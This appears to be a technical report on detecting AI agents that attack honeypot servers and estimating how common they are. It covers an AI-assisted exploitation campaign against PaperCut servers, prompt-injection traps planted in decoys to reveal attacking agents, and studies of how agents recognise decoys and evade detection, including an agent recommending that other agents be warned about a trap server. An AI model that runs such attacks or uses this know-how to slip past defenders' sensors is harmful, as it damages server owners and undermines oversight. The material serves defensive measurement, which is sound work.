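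Blackpoint attributes less of the attack to the agents. The program that attacked the servers could handle 200 targets at once and repeat its attempts for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint describes this program, and the scripts that filtered targets and chose which to retry, as deterministic automation. The model worked out why attempts had failed, changed the code and planned the next round. On 1 September, for example, a summary sorted 291 failed targets by cause. A later fix let the program detect servers that accepted only encrypted connections, and the next run completed eight more targets. Blackpoint concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", and that the files do not identify the model behind every change.

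Both companies seem to be describing the same run. Blackpoint found that the program was given 517 targets on 1 September. Subtracting the 291 failures leaves 226, close to GreyNoise's figure of more than 223 systems by the end of that day. The number of agents is less certain. Hundreds of agents could have started and supervised copies of the program, or GreyNoise may have counted each SSH session as an agent. The 11 break-ins in 26 seconds fit a program with 200 parallel workers at least as well as they fit 11 models reading results.

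GreyNoise also points to victims in countries the attacker had told the agents to avoid, as an example of agents disobeying orders. Its table lists 20 such victims, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. But Blackpoint found that the list of countries to avoid changed during the campaign, with a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. The attacker also looked up each target's country in a free database, which may have contained errors. Either could explain the 20 victims without any agent disobeying.

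A decoy imitating PaperCut might have recorded a quick check of its login page, a failed exploit, and a different exploit the next day, which would look like a visitor adapting to failure. According to Blackpoint, scripts sent all of those requests, and an agent rewrote the scripts in between. The campaign therefore counts as one that agents helped to run. Whether its individual sessions count as agent sessions depends on which company's account is more accurate.

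### A grading scheme

The four grades below work with any kind of evidence. Palisade's two grades, potential and confirmed, depend on a particular trap, so they don't apply to captures like these.

| Grade | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Documented | Prompts, session logs or the operator's files show a model directing the attack, and times or addresses tie them to it |
| Strong | The visitor understood text it could not have known in advance, and something about that same step makes a person unlikely, such as an instant reply or a password masked by a harness |
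| Moderate | The visitor probably understood unfamiliar text, but a person or a purpose-built script is still a reasonable explanation |
| Weak | Ordinary scripts or people regularly produce everything in the log |

Graders have to specify what each grade applies to, because an agent can run a campaign whose individual attacks are scripted, or use one machine to attack another.

| Capture | Best evidence | Main alternative or doubt | Grade |
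|---|---|---|---|
| Beelzebub, 58 requests | Changes of tool and strategy | A person with ordinary tools, or several Tor users | Weak |
| MadPot, 94 actions | Correct use of invented tools, five ways of moving data | A script that chooses tools by name, or a person using one | Moderate |
| Zenity, Strix | The agent's own instructions | How much the operator steered it | Documented, for the attack on the shop |
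| Shibboleth, DeepSeek-V4.1 | A current model's name, given to a decoy that offers no example | A person who typed it | Moderate |
| PaperCut | Notes in an assistant's voice on the attacker's machine | Scripts may have sent the attacks themselves | Documented for the campaign, weak for a single server's log |

Both documented cases rest on material that a decoy imitating an ordinary server would never receive. None of the five is graded strong, the highest grade such a decoy can normally reach. Palisade's fast session is close to that grade, but only its median response time is public. MadPot's session could get a higher grade if Amazon published the tool descriptions and the exact times of the requests around them.

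## Finding out what the sensors miss and what they wrongly flag

Grading only works on visitors that somebody has already noticed. To estimate the number of agents from a few flagged visitors, a honeypot's owner also needs to know the sensor's sensitivity and false positive rate. Sensitivity is the share of agents reaching the sensor that it flags, and the agents it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of all other visitors that it flags as agents. Nobody appears to have published either rate for a sensor on the open internet, but laboratory studies give some idea of sensitivity, and simple arithmetic shows how low the false positive rate has to be.

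### Where agents drop out

An agent can escape the count in six ways.

| What the agent does | What the decoy logs | Can a laboratory measure how often? |
|---|---|---|
| Never contacts the decoy | Nothing | No, because it depends on how real operators choose targets |
| Leaves before meeting the trap | A connection, perhaps a few commands | Partly, because test agents usually have one target and real ones may have thousands |
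| Meets the trap and ignores it | Ordinary attack commands | Yes, for the models and harnesses tested |
| Recognises the decoy and leaves | A visit that stops early | Yes, but the rate depends on what the operator told the agent |
| Acts on the trap, but slowly | A visit that looks like a person's | Yes |
| Writes a script that makes the contact | A scripted bot | Partly, because the reason to write one grows with the number of targets |

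A sensor's sensitivity is the product of the fractions of agents that pass each stage of detection. Suppose 100 agents reach an SSH decoy, 60 stay long enough to see the trap, 30 of those act on it, and 12 of those reply fast enough to pass a timing rule. The sensitivity is 30% without the timing rule and 12% with it. A laboratory test that puts every agent directly in front of the trap would give 50% without the timing rule, because it excludes the 40 agents that left before seeing it.

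Sensitivity covers only agents that reach the sensor, but agents that never make contact are also missing from any estimate for the whole internet. Some operators may remove decoys from their target lists before an agent starts work. Bridges and colleagues note that scripts for identifying common honeypots already exist, and cite a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots online by their default responses. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites another study that found 7,605, of which 1,938 ran Cowrie. Owners had not updated 27% of those honeypots in the previous 31 months.

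An attacker's target list could show how many agents a decoy misses this way, which the decoy's own log can't. Blackpoint found the PaperCut attacker's lists, so anyone who was running a PaperCut decoy at the time could in principle check whether the decoy's address was on them.

Other agents make contact with a decoy and then leave. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini a small budget and a pool of 20 machines, eight of them decoys. The agent could check a machine before and after breaking in. The check before the break-in rejected four of the eight decoys and none of the 12 real machines. The check afterwards identified every decoy in the test, and the average amount spent on a decoy fell from about $0.50 to $0.04.

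That perfect score depended heavily on the laboratory setup. The researchers had given the real machines and the decoys different network restrictions, and the second check relied on that difference. Real servers and decoys on the internet don't differ so consistently. Still, the experiment suggests putting traps in the login banner or the output of the first command, because an agent that checks a machine right after logging in might see a message there but would leave before opening a file.

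An agent may also leave a trap alone because a better target is available. *Optional Traps* (2026) tests whether agents take decoys and bait credentials when there is also a real weakness they could exploit. Most tests of traps, including Shibboleth's, don't give agents that choice.

### A trap that reveals an agent without naming it

An injection can get a model to respond without revealing which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues tried AgentDojo's "important message" injection on five current models, 30 runs produced 27 replies, none of which gave the model's true name. The experiment compared four versions of their MCP server. The first had the compulsory field for the model's name. The second had no such field, but included a web address that recorded anything a visitor sent to it. The other two were copies of the second with the injection added, and one of these wrongly addressed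 the agent as Mixtral, an older model.

Each model attacked each version three times. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and two GLM and two DeepSeek models ran in Hermes Agent. The agents gave their true model name in the required field in 14 of 15 runs. The replies to the injection were empty, contained a placeholder such as "test-model", or repeated the name Mixtral.

The injection failed completely at identifying models but did much better at detecting that one was present. Normally, only something that reads and acts on text would send a reply to an address because a paragraph of English asked for one, and the reply doesn't have to be true to be counted. However, the 27 replies don't translate into a sensitivity of 90%, because one run could produce several. An owner needs the share of runs with at least one reply, compared with the same share on the plain server.

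The injection also led many agents to recognise the decoy. The researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, leaving out runs in which an agent had seen the laboratory's own name for the machine, which contained the word "trap". In all 21 remaining runs with an injection, the agent called the message a prompt injection while it was attacking, and in 12 it also called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators about it, and one ended its report by recommending that other agents be warned about the server. With the compulsory field, no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack, though in two of nine runs the agent called it suspicious when the researchers asked afterwards.

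A decoy that detects agents today can miss more of them over time as operators add the decoy's address to their lists of addresses to avoid. A sensor that relies on an obvious injection should probably change address often, or use the injection only on visitors that a quieter test has already flagged.

### How often agents recognise a decoy

Cordeiro and colleagues used Rouxii, an attack framework they built, to test whether AI models recognise decoys. Three open models, small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, examined 11 arrangements of real and decoy services over 12 rounds. The decoys were Cowrie and two that imitate industrial equipment, Conpot and GasPot. Half the Rouxii runs included guidance on recognising these decoys. The researchers also ran two older attack frameworks, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, without guidance.

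In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) studied web honeypots that use a language model to write their replies. They had agents, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, attack imitations of 16 web applications. The researchers told the agents that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

| Attacker | Decoys | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii with guidance | All | 97% |
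| Rouxii without guidance | All | 19% |
| Rouxii with guidance | Cowrie only | 98% (141 of 144) |
| Rouxii without guidance | Cowrie only | 68% (98 of 144) |
| PentestGPT | All | 11% |
| HackingBuddy | Cowrie only | 16% |
| Honeyval's agents | Web decoys run by a model | 24% |
| Honeyval's agents | The same, attempting prompt injection | 50% |

The prompt alone caused the jump from 19% to 97%, since the models and tools were the same. Guided agents mistook the one real service in the test for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. But Cordeiro and colleagues had given them the signs of these particular decoys and a rule for classifying them. The 97% measures how well a model applies a rule it was given, and agents would probably recognize an unfamiliar decoy less often.

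For SSH sensors, the 68% figure is more worrying because those agents had no guidance. One of the three models, Gemma 4, recognised Cowrie all 48 times. These results may overstate the risk a little, since the framework asked the model to classify each service and gave "honeypot" as a possible answer. An agent told only to steal passwords may never consider whether it is in a honeypot. Reworr and Volkov had also altered their copy of Cowrie to make it harder to recognise.

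PentestGPT instead scored low because it returned a verdict on only 382 of 1,008 decoy services and got stuck on most of the others. An agent that gets stuck won't recognise the decoy, but it may not reach the trap either.

In Honeyval, Vero and colleagues told the model behind the decoy to attempt prompt injection on suspected agents. Agents then recognised the decoy twice as often, and the average visit fell from 78.5 requests to 49.1. Simple decoys with fixed rules did even worse, with agents recognising them far more often and visits averaging 30.7 requests. Gemini CLI called decoys honeypots at a high rate, but it said the same about real applications almost as often, so its verdicts were of little use.

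An agent may still attack a decoy after recognising it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 174 pieces of text, such as file listings and web server logs, to 21 models and asked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time. When a model had called something a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it in 73% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed traps far more often than Llama 4 Maverick (98% against 10%), but the two chose to attack traps at similar rates (73% and 68%).

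The human comparison comes from *Honeyquest* (2024), by Kahlhofer and colleagues, in which 35 professionals and 12 hacking competition players answered the same kind of questions. They fell for traps about 37% of the time. The models also found more of the genuine weaknesses (77.6%, against 44% for the humans), so part of the gap may simply be because the models tend to mark more lines.

The models in Honeyquest only had to mark a line, whereas an agent with a budget has to decide whether to spend money on it. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. hrbrmstr also describes a conflicting study by the company Tracebit, in which a warning about possible decoys sharply reduced AI attackers' success. The Honeyquest result suggests that bait could work as an alarm, but it offers little help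 in telling agents from people. If 78.5% of agents and 37% of people take a piece of bait, taking it only about doubles the odds that the visitor is an agent.

### Agents that answer too slowly

Palisade's 1.7-second limit, set using GPT-4o, is too short for the Kimi-K3 agent whose log Pasquini and colleagues published in part. In the last 40 seconds of the published part, the median gap between requests was 4.7 seconds and the shortest was 3.9 seconds.

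The length of the texts explains only some of this, because the last three requests needed almost no new writing and still took about four seconds each, which was presumably close to this agent's minimum for any step. Anyone reading such a log on an SSH decoy would tend to think the visitor was a person.

Raising the limit to ten seconds would include Kimi-K3, but it would also include any person who could read the message and type the 19 characters of `cat8193 /Washington` in that time. No single limit can separate agents from people well if slow agents and quick people take about the same time.

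Asking for a longer answer separates agents from people better. Kimi-K3 wrote its longer texts at up to about 400 words a minute, so a limit on the time per word would catch that agent without flagging anyone typing by hand. The limit could also flag a person pasting text from a chatbot, so a honeypot's owner would have to measure how long pasting takes.

### Agents that send a script instead

Agents often write small programs to do repetitive work. Vero and colleagues saw their agents write Python scripts that sent a whole set of requests at once. If a script contacts the decoy and the agent reads the results later, the session looks like a scripted bot in the log. That label is correct for the session, but somebody counting campaigns could wrongly conclude that no agent was involved.

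The owner can sometimes link a script to a later visitor by putting a different key to the honeypot in each reply, since a visitor that uses the key must have the script's output. This fails if the script saves only the fields it was looking for and discards the key.

Laboratory tests can measure how often an agent writes such a script for one target. They are much weaker evidence about an operator with 50,000 targets, for whom calling a model at every step would be slow and expensive. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that their tests represent attacks on a chosen target and don't extend to large untargeted campaigns.

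### How eight false alarms could arise

One false alarm per million interactions sounds like an excellent record. Over the three months that Reworr and Volkov reported, it would have produced

8,130,731 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 8.1 false alarms.

A sensor that wrongly flagged one in a million ordinary interactions could have produced all eight detections even if no agents were present. Some of the eight may still be real, and the fast session in particular has separate evidence. But the total can't establish that agents were present unless the false positive rate is well below one in a million, and nobody has measured that rate.

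The calculation unrealistically assumes that every interaction is equally likely to cause a false alarm. False alarms come from small groups of visitors who are much more likely to cause one. Suppose 400 of the eight million interactions were visits from people typing by hand, and 2% of those people tried the secret command out of curiosity. They would also cause eight false alarms. The owner can't measure that 2% rate by testing more bots.

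Curious intruders are the most obvious source of false flags, and the timing rule keeps them out of the "confirmed" grade only. Researchers and students who have read about the decoy are a growing source, because Palisade published the command `cat8193` along with its answer. Some may connect to try the command, and others may send their own agent, which the sensor would correctly flag even though no attack was taking place. An owner can reduce this confusion by giving each decoy a new, unpublished command. A visitor who then types `cat8193` on a server that never mentions it must have learned about it elsewhere.

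Software that repeats text or follows links is harder to exclude because it responds quickly. A program that happened to return the banner's one-word command would also pass Palisade's timing test and count as a "confirmed" agent. Some security tools visit every web address they find in a page or log, so they could set off a trap that asks the visitor to contact an address.

A network owner can use control decoys to estimate how many visitors flagged on the other decoys were echoing text or experimenting rather than obeying an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues' plain server had the recording address but no message asking anyone to use it. On a live network, the owner could print the command or address on some decoys without any instruction, then count the visitors who use it anyway.

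### Calibrating a sensor

The sensor's owner has to test it with visitors of known types to measure both error rates. Bridges and colleagues divide attackers into scripted bots, agents and people, and the test needs all three. They also describe a shortage of suitable test data. The owner should fix the sensor's rules before the test begins, because adjusting a time limit after seeing the results will make the error rates look better than they are.

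Pasquini and colleagues' main test, with its mix of models, harnesses and goals, is a good starting point for choosing the agents. A test meant for counting should add some agents that know about honeypots and some with a long list of targets, including real machines. It should also record how many agents reached each stage, so that the honeypot's owner can see whether agents missed the trap, ignored it or answered too late.

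Small details can spoil such a test. In the injection experiment, a machine name containing "trap" affected 20 of the 60 runs. Test agents should attack from outside the owner's network and see only what a real attacker would see.

The same agents should also attack a real, vulnerable version of the service. Vero and colleagues did this for all 16 applications. Claude Code broke into 98.8% of the vulnerable ones, so it was unlikely to have given up on a decoy for lack of skill. Without this check, a decoy's owner could wrongly conclude that the decoy drove an agent away, when the agent would have failed against the real service too.

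A small test gives only an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. If the sensor flags 30 of 40 agents, the estimate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The mix of models matters even more. Suppose the sensor flags 90% of agents running one model and 10% of those running another. Its overall sensitivity is 50% if the two models are equally common, but only 18% if nine out of ten real agents run the second. Nobody knows the real mix, so the sensor's owner should publish the sensitivity for each model as well as the average.

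To measure how often the sensors wrongly flag scripts, the owner can run captured attack programs and ordinary scanners against the decoy in an isolated network. If n independent tests produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a rate that high would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million independent tests with no false alarms. Every run of the same script would behave the same way, so the variety of scripts matters more than the number of runs.

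Researchers can use old logs to check for false alarms in rules that use only timing or commands. The records that Munteanu and colleagues collected begin in December 2021, before anyone had agents of this kind, so every visitor such a rule flags in the earliest months is a false alarm. Researchers can't test a trap that depends on text this way, because the visitors in old logs never saw the text.

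People are the most expensive group to test and probably the most important. The owner should recruit some with hacking experience, let some use a chatbot, and tell none of them about the trap. A group of 47, the size of Honeyquest's, would be a start, but even if none of them set off the trap, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. That would mean up to about 25 false alarms among the 400 human visits in the earlier example.

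The owner has to repeat all this whenever important new models or harnesses appear, and again after publishing how the sensor works. Keeping one old agent in every round helps explain missed detections. If the sensor starts missing the old agent too, something has gone wrong with the sensor, but if it misses only the new ones, the models have changed. The old agent should run on a downloadable model, because companies withdraw their hosted ones. Pasquini and colleagues already list GPT-4o as retired, so Palisade's original tests probably can't be repeated exactly.

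Between rounds, a known agent should visit every live sensor on a schedule, and its visits should be labelled and left out of the data. Cordeiro and colleagues found that an attacker could disable the honeypot Conpot while its ports still appeared open and its log recorded nothing unusual. A sensor disabled this way looks the same in the data as one that no agent has visited.

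## Turning detections into a prevalence estimate

Palisade's decoys provide the only long public series of counts, so the calculations here use them, with assumed error rates.

### The raw rate and its margin of error

By December 2025, the dashboard that Reworr and Volkov maintained showed 14 potential agents in 16,629,593 interactions. The raw rate is

14 / 16,629,593 ≈ 0.84 per million interactions.

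For the three confirmed agents, the rate is 0.18 per million. Reworr's post *Hunting for AI Hackers* gave a similar figure after the first three months, about one per million attacks. That figure was based on eight detections, only one of which had also passed the timing test.

All these rates divide the number of visits by the number of interactions, which are smaller units than visits, because the number of sessions in which a visitor could have read the injected text isn't public.

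If the same decoys had run for another 14 months under identical conditions, the count would probably not have been exactly 14 again. Statisticians usually describe the number of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the average number of events is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The owner of a honeypot knows k and wants to know λ. An exact 95% interval covers the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. At the lower end, a count of k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, a count of k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

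| Grade | Detections | 95% interval for the average | Per million interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| Potential | 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 | 0.46 to 1.41 |

*Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) explains this method for counting relapses in neurological patients. It also describes a shortcut, k ± 1.96√k, which works for large counts. But for three detections, the shortcut gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4, and the number of agents can't be negative.

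### Repeat visits widen the interval

The interval should be wider than 7.7 to 23.5, because the Poisson distribution assumes that detections are independent, and three addresses made ten of the 14 visits Palisade detected. If the operator of one of those addresses had chosen a different target that month, four detections could have disappeared together.

Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*, deals with the same problem in statistics on violent deaths, where one incident can kill several people. He treats the incidents as independent and lets the number of deaths in each one vary. Applied to honeypots, with addresses in place of incidents, his 95% interval runs from C / m to C × m, where

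m = exp(1.96 × √(ΣCᵢ²) / C).

C is the total number of detections, Cᵢ is the number from address i, and ΣCᵢ² is the sum of the squares of those numbers. For Palisade's seven addresses,

ΣCᵢ² = 4² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 40.

This makes m about 2.4 and the interval 5.8 to 33.9 detections, or 0.35 to 2.0 per million interactions. If the two neighbouring addresses in India belong to one operator, the sum rises to 56 and the interval widens to 4.9 to 39.9 detections.

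In Kegler's simulations, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only about 85% of the time when clustering was heaviest, while the adjusted interval did so close to 95% of the time. But those simulations averaged at least ten incidents and had milder clustering than Palisade's data. Palisade has only seven addresses, so even the adjusted interval is rough.

### Correcting for the sensor's mistakes

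The raw rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed agents. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for both in 1978, for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. It uses four quantities:

- r, the observed rate, is the share of visitors that the sensor flags.
- p is the prevalence, the share that really are agents.
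- s is the sensitivity.
- f is the false positive rate.

Flagged visitors are either agents that the sensor caught or other visitors that it flagged by mistake, so

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

The subtraction in the numerator removes the false alarms, and the division corrects for the agents that the sensor missed. All four quantities have to use the same unit, so this example counts each of Palisade's detections as one contact among the 16.63 million.

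If the sensor flags 10% of agents and never raises a false alarm, the 14 detections imply 14 / 0.1 = 140 agent contacts, or 8.4 per million. If it instead wrongly flags one in every two million other contacts, about 8.3 of the 14 detections would be false alarms, leaving 5.7 real ones. Dividing 5.7 by 0.1 gives about 57 agent contacts, or 3.4 per million, which is less than half the first estimate.

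The same figures also give the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged visitors that really are agents. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as s × p divided by the observed rate. In the second case it is 5.7 / 14, or about 41%, so most detections would be false alarms.

Medical researchers have had trouble with false positives even when using far better tests. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had tried the test on 32 women known to be HIV-negative, and one tested positive. That suggests a false positive rate of about 3%, which lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring the false positive rate on only 32 women.

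A 2020 survey in Santa Clara county, California, had a similar problem. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive for coronavirus antibodies, or 1.5%. If the test wrongly flagged 1.5% of uninfected people, all 50 could have been false alarms. The survey's researchers eventually published an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reached similar results only by assuming that the test's false positive rate was close to the 0.5% measured in trials. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for uncertainty in the test's error rates, the lower end of its interval fell to 0.09%.

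### Reporting a range when sensitivity is unknown

The count alone isn't enough to tell whether agents are rare and easy to detect or common and hard to detect. If there are no false alarms, 14 detections could come from 14 agent contacts at 100% sensitivity, 140 at 10%, or 1,400 at 1%. More traffic would give a more precise estimate of sensitivity times prevalence, but separating the two requires measuring sensitivity in tests with known agents.

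Until such tests exist, the owner can publish the result under several assumptions. This table shows how many agent contacts Palisade's 14 detections would imply under each one.

| Sensitivity | No false positives | 0.25 per million | 0.5 per million | 1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 20 | 11 | Below zero |
| 10% | 140 | 98 | 57 | Below zero |
| 1% | 1,400 | 980 | 570 | Below zero |

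The last column is negative because a false positive rate of one per million would produce 16.6 false alarms on average, more than the 14 detections. That rate is still possible, because a sensor that averaged 16.6 false alarms would produce 14 or fewer nearly a third of the time. If it is the true rate, there may have been no agents at all. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding assumptions that give impossible results, since they can't have produced the observed rate, but that would be too hasty with so few detections. A false positive rate well above two per million is hard to reconcile with the count, even after allowing for repeat visits.

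The published range should also include the margin of error from chance. Suppose the owner thinks the sensitivity is between 5% and 50% and that false alarms are negligible. Dividing the lower end of Kegler's interval by the higher sensitivity gives 5.8 / 0.5 ≈ 12 agent contacts, and dividing the upper end by the lower sensitivity gives 33.9 / 0.05 ≈ 680. That range is roughly 0.7 to 41 contacts per million. If the false positive rate could be as high as 0.35 per million, the lower end falls to zero.

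Such a range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only 0.84 per million. The owner should state the assumed sensitivities next to the range so that readers who think 5% is too low or too high can redo the division.

Calibration narrows the range. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) when the error rates come from tests. If agents are rare and false alarms negligible, it simplifies to approximately

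(standard error / estimate)² ≈ 1/k + (1 − s) / (t × s),

where k is the number of detections in the field and t is the number of known agents in the test. To allow for repeat visits, the owner can replace 1/k with Kegler's ΣCᵢ² / C².

Suppose a test with 40 known agents flags four of them, a sensitivity of 10%. For Palisade's count, the first term is then 40/196 ≈ 0.20 and the second is 0.9/4 ≈ 0.23, so the test contributes about as much uncertainty as the field data. The 95% interval for the number of agent contacts, calculated on the logarithmic scale that Kegler uses, is roughly 40 to 510. Testing 400 agents and flagging 40 would narrow it to about 55 to 360. Testing even more agents would narrow it only slightly further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only seven addresses.

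This assumes that the test agents resemble the real ones. If they don't, the calculated interval will be too narrow and possibly in the wrong place.

### Testing for a trend

Palisade recorded eight detections in its first 8.13 million interactions and six in the next 8.50 million. The rates are 0.98 and 0.71 per million, so the later rate is about 30% lower.

The owner can check whether chance could explain the drop by taking the total of 14 detections as given. The second period had 51% of the traffic, so if the rate had not changed, each detection would have had a 51% chance of falling in that period. Six or fewer of the 14 would then have fallen in it about 36% of the time, so the drop is no evidence of a real change.

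By the same reasoning, six out of 14 is compatible with a true share between about 18% and 71%. Converting this interval into ratios and adjusting for the slightly different amounts of traffic gives 0.2 to 2.4, so the rate of detections may have fallen by four fifths or more than doubled. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* finds that this exact method gives wider intervals than the alternatives when there are few cases, and that the difference has almost disappeared by 60 cases. Repeat visits are a bigger problem for Palisade's data. They make the interval too narrow, because one address's four visits could easily account for the gap between eight and six.

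The fall looks much steeper when detections are counted per month. They fell from 2.7 a month in the first period, which lasted about three months, to 0.5 a month in the second, which lasted about eleven. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.2, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.67, which appears to rule out a steady rate. But total traffic per day also fell by about two thirds. If some decoys had gone offline, the monthly figures would fall even if agents were as active as before. The monthly figures would be the better measure if a few busy bots had stopped connecting, since the number of bots doesn't affect the number of agents. The best denominator would be the number of days each decoy was working.

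The choice of starting date matters even more. Reworr and Volkov had recorded six detections in 813,202 interactions by October 2024, so the first period can be split in two.

| Period | Interactions | Detections | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few weeks, to October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 7,317,529 | 2 | 0.27 |
| January to December 2025 | 8,498,862 | 6 | 0.71 |

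The rate rises 2.6-fold in 2025 if counting starts in October 2024, but falls if counting starts a few weeks earlier. The rise is also weak evidence, because its interval runs from about 0.5 to 26. The early burst is much harder to attribute to chance if its six detections were independent, but a single curious visitor who kept coming back could have produced most of them. A honeypot's owner should choose the periods to compare before looking at the detections.

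Changes in sensitivity can hide real growth. If there are no false alarms, then

true ratio = observed ratio × (earlier sensitivity / later sensitivity).

Suppose Palisade's decoys caught 30% of agents in the first period but 5% in the second, because newer models recognised the injections. The eight early detections would then represent about 27 agent contacts, and the six later ones 120. Relative to traffic, agents would have become 4.3 times as common even though detections fell by 28%. The 30% and 5% are invented, but a drop that large is plausible given how easily current models recognise AgentDojo's message.

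Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group with its own error rates before comparing them. For a trend, that means measuring sensitivity separately for each period, with the models in use at the time. An owner who has only one overall figure has to assume that sensitivity stayed constant, and the correction then leaves the observed ratio between periods unchanged.

### What zero detections can show

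The 3/n limit for false alarms works for detections too. If a sensor has flagged none of n independent visitors, its detection rate r is probably below 3/n, which approximates the exact solution of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. To turn this into a limit on prevalence, the owner divides by the sensitivity:

p < 3 / (n × s).

A sensor with no detections in 100,000 sessions has a detection rate below 30 per million. If its sensitivity is 10%, agents could make up as many as 300 per million sessions, or 0.03%. Without a known sensitivity, the result sets no upper limit on prevalence.

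All three confirmed detections on Palisade's dashboard had apparently arrived by mid-2025, when the total stood at 12.4 million interactions. The next 4.2 million produced none, but this doesn't show that fast agents had disappeared. The upper limit for those 4.2 million is 0.7 per million, about three times the earlier rate of 0.24. At the earlier rate, the decoys would have recorded only one more confirmed agent on average, and none at all 36% of the time.

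The same rule applies to laboratory tests. When Pasquini and colleagues used an injection to ask agents for their model's name, none gave the true one in 30 runs. A sensor that counted only true names would therefore have a sensitivity below about 10% against those agents. That limit treats the 30 runs as independent, although they came from five models that ran six times each. If a model always behaves the same way, there are really only five observations, and the limit rises to about 45%. (For numbers this small, 3/n is inaccurate, and the exact formula is needed.)

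Fairly little traffic is enough to rule out a high prevalence. A sensor with 10% sensitivity needs 3 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 3,000 sessions without a detection to show that agents run fewer than 1% of sessions. At the average traffic that Munteanu and colleagues recorded, one SSH decoy would collect that many sessions with commands in about four days, but the conclusion would apply only to that decoy in those four days.

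### From a few decoys to the internet

All the intervals so far describe how much the count might vary if the same decoys ran again, not how much it would differ on other decoys. Palisade's 16.6 million interactions came from only ten addresses, so for conclusions about other servers the sample size is closer to ten.

An owner with separate figures for each decoy can estimate this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. A computer draws ten decoys at random from the real ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate for that set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suppose nine of the 14 detections had come from one decoy, five from another and none from the other eight. About 11% of the random sets would include neither of those two decoys and give a rate of zero, so the interval would start at zero. Palisade has not published detections by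 decoy, so nobody outside Palisade can do this calculation.

The bootstrap still treats the ten decoys as a random sample of some larger group, although they weren't one. Reworr and Volkov chose the countries, registered tempting domain names and listed the decoys on search engines.

Reweighting can correct part of such a bias. If half the decoys are in commercial data centres but 80% of real SSH servers are, the owner can give the data-centre decoys more weight. The effect can be large, as in the Santa Clara survey, where weighting the sample to match the county's population raised the 50 positive tests to the equivalent of 94. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, weighting before correcting for test errors can understate the uncertainty. Weighting also works only for characteristics the owner has measured, and it cannot correct for a service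 that none of the decoys imitates.

A rate per interaction is also a poor guide to how many attackers use agents. In the standard theory of how technologies spread, the first 2.5% of adopters are "innovators". Reworr's post concludes that agents were at this stage because their share of attacks was far below 2.5%. But the honeypots counted interactions, not the people or organisations that had adopted agents, which is what the theory's percentages refer to.

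Suppose 1,000 operators attack the decoys. Ten use agents that make 14 interactions each, and the other 990 run scripts that make 16,800 each. Agents then account for 140 of about 16.6 million interactions, or 8.4 per million, even though 1% of the operators use them. Palisade's count implies the same rate at 10% sensitivity. The post may well have been right that adoption was at an early stage, but we can't tell from the rate per interaction.

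The rate is an even weaker guide to harm. Most of the interactions in the denominator are repetitive bot attempts that would not damage a server with a strong password. If the agents from the PaperCut campaign had also visited Palisade's decoys, they might have added only one or two detections.

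## Checking claims that agentic attacks are rising

In the last months of 2026, government agencies, security companies and news outlets reported steep rises in attacks involving AI. Most of their figures don't come from sensors built to recognise agents, so nobody can correct those figures for missed agents and false alarms. Readers can still work out what each figure counts and what else could have made it rise.

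### Five questions about a reported rise

1. Which attacks could have entered the count? Attacks on one company's customers, or on one network of decoys, may follow a different trend from attacks in general.
2. What is the unit? Exploit attempts, breaches, accounts and criminal groups can grow at very different rates.
3. How did anyone establish that AI was involved? A captured prompt is much better evidence than an investigator's impression that an attack was fast.
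4. Did the effort to detect these attacks change? More decoys, new detection rules or a well-publicised warning can all raise a count.
5. Who benefits from the figure? A company that sells defences has a reason to publish alarming numbers. That doesn't make them wrong, but it makes the other four answers more important.

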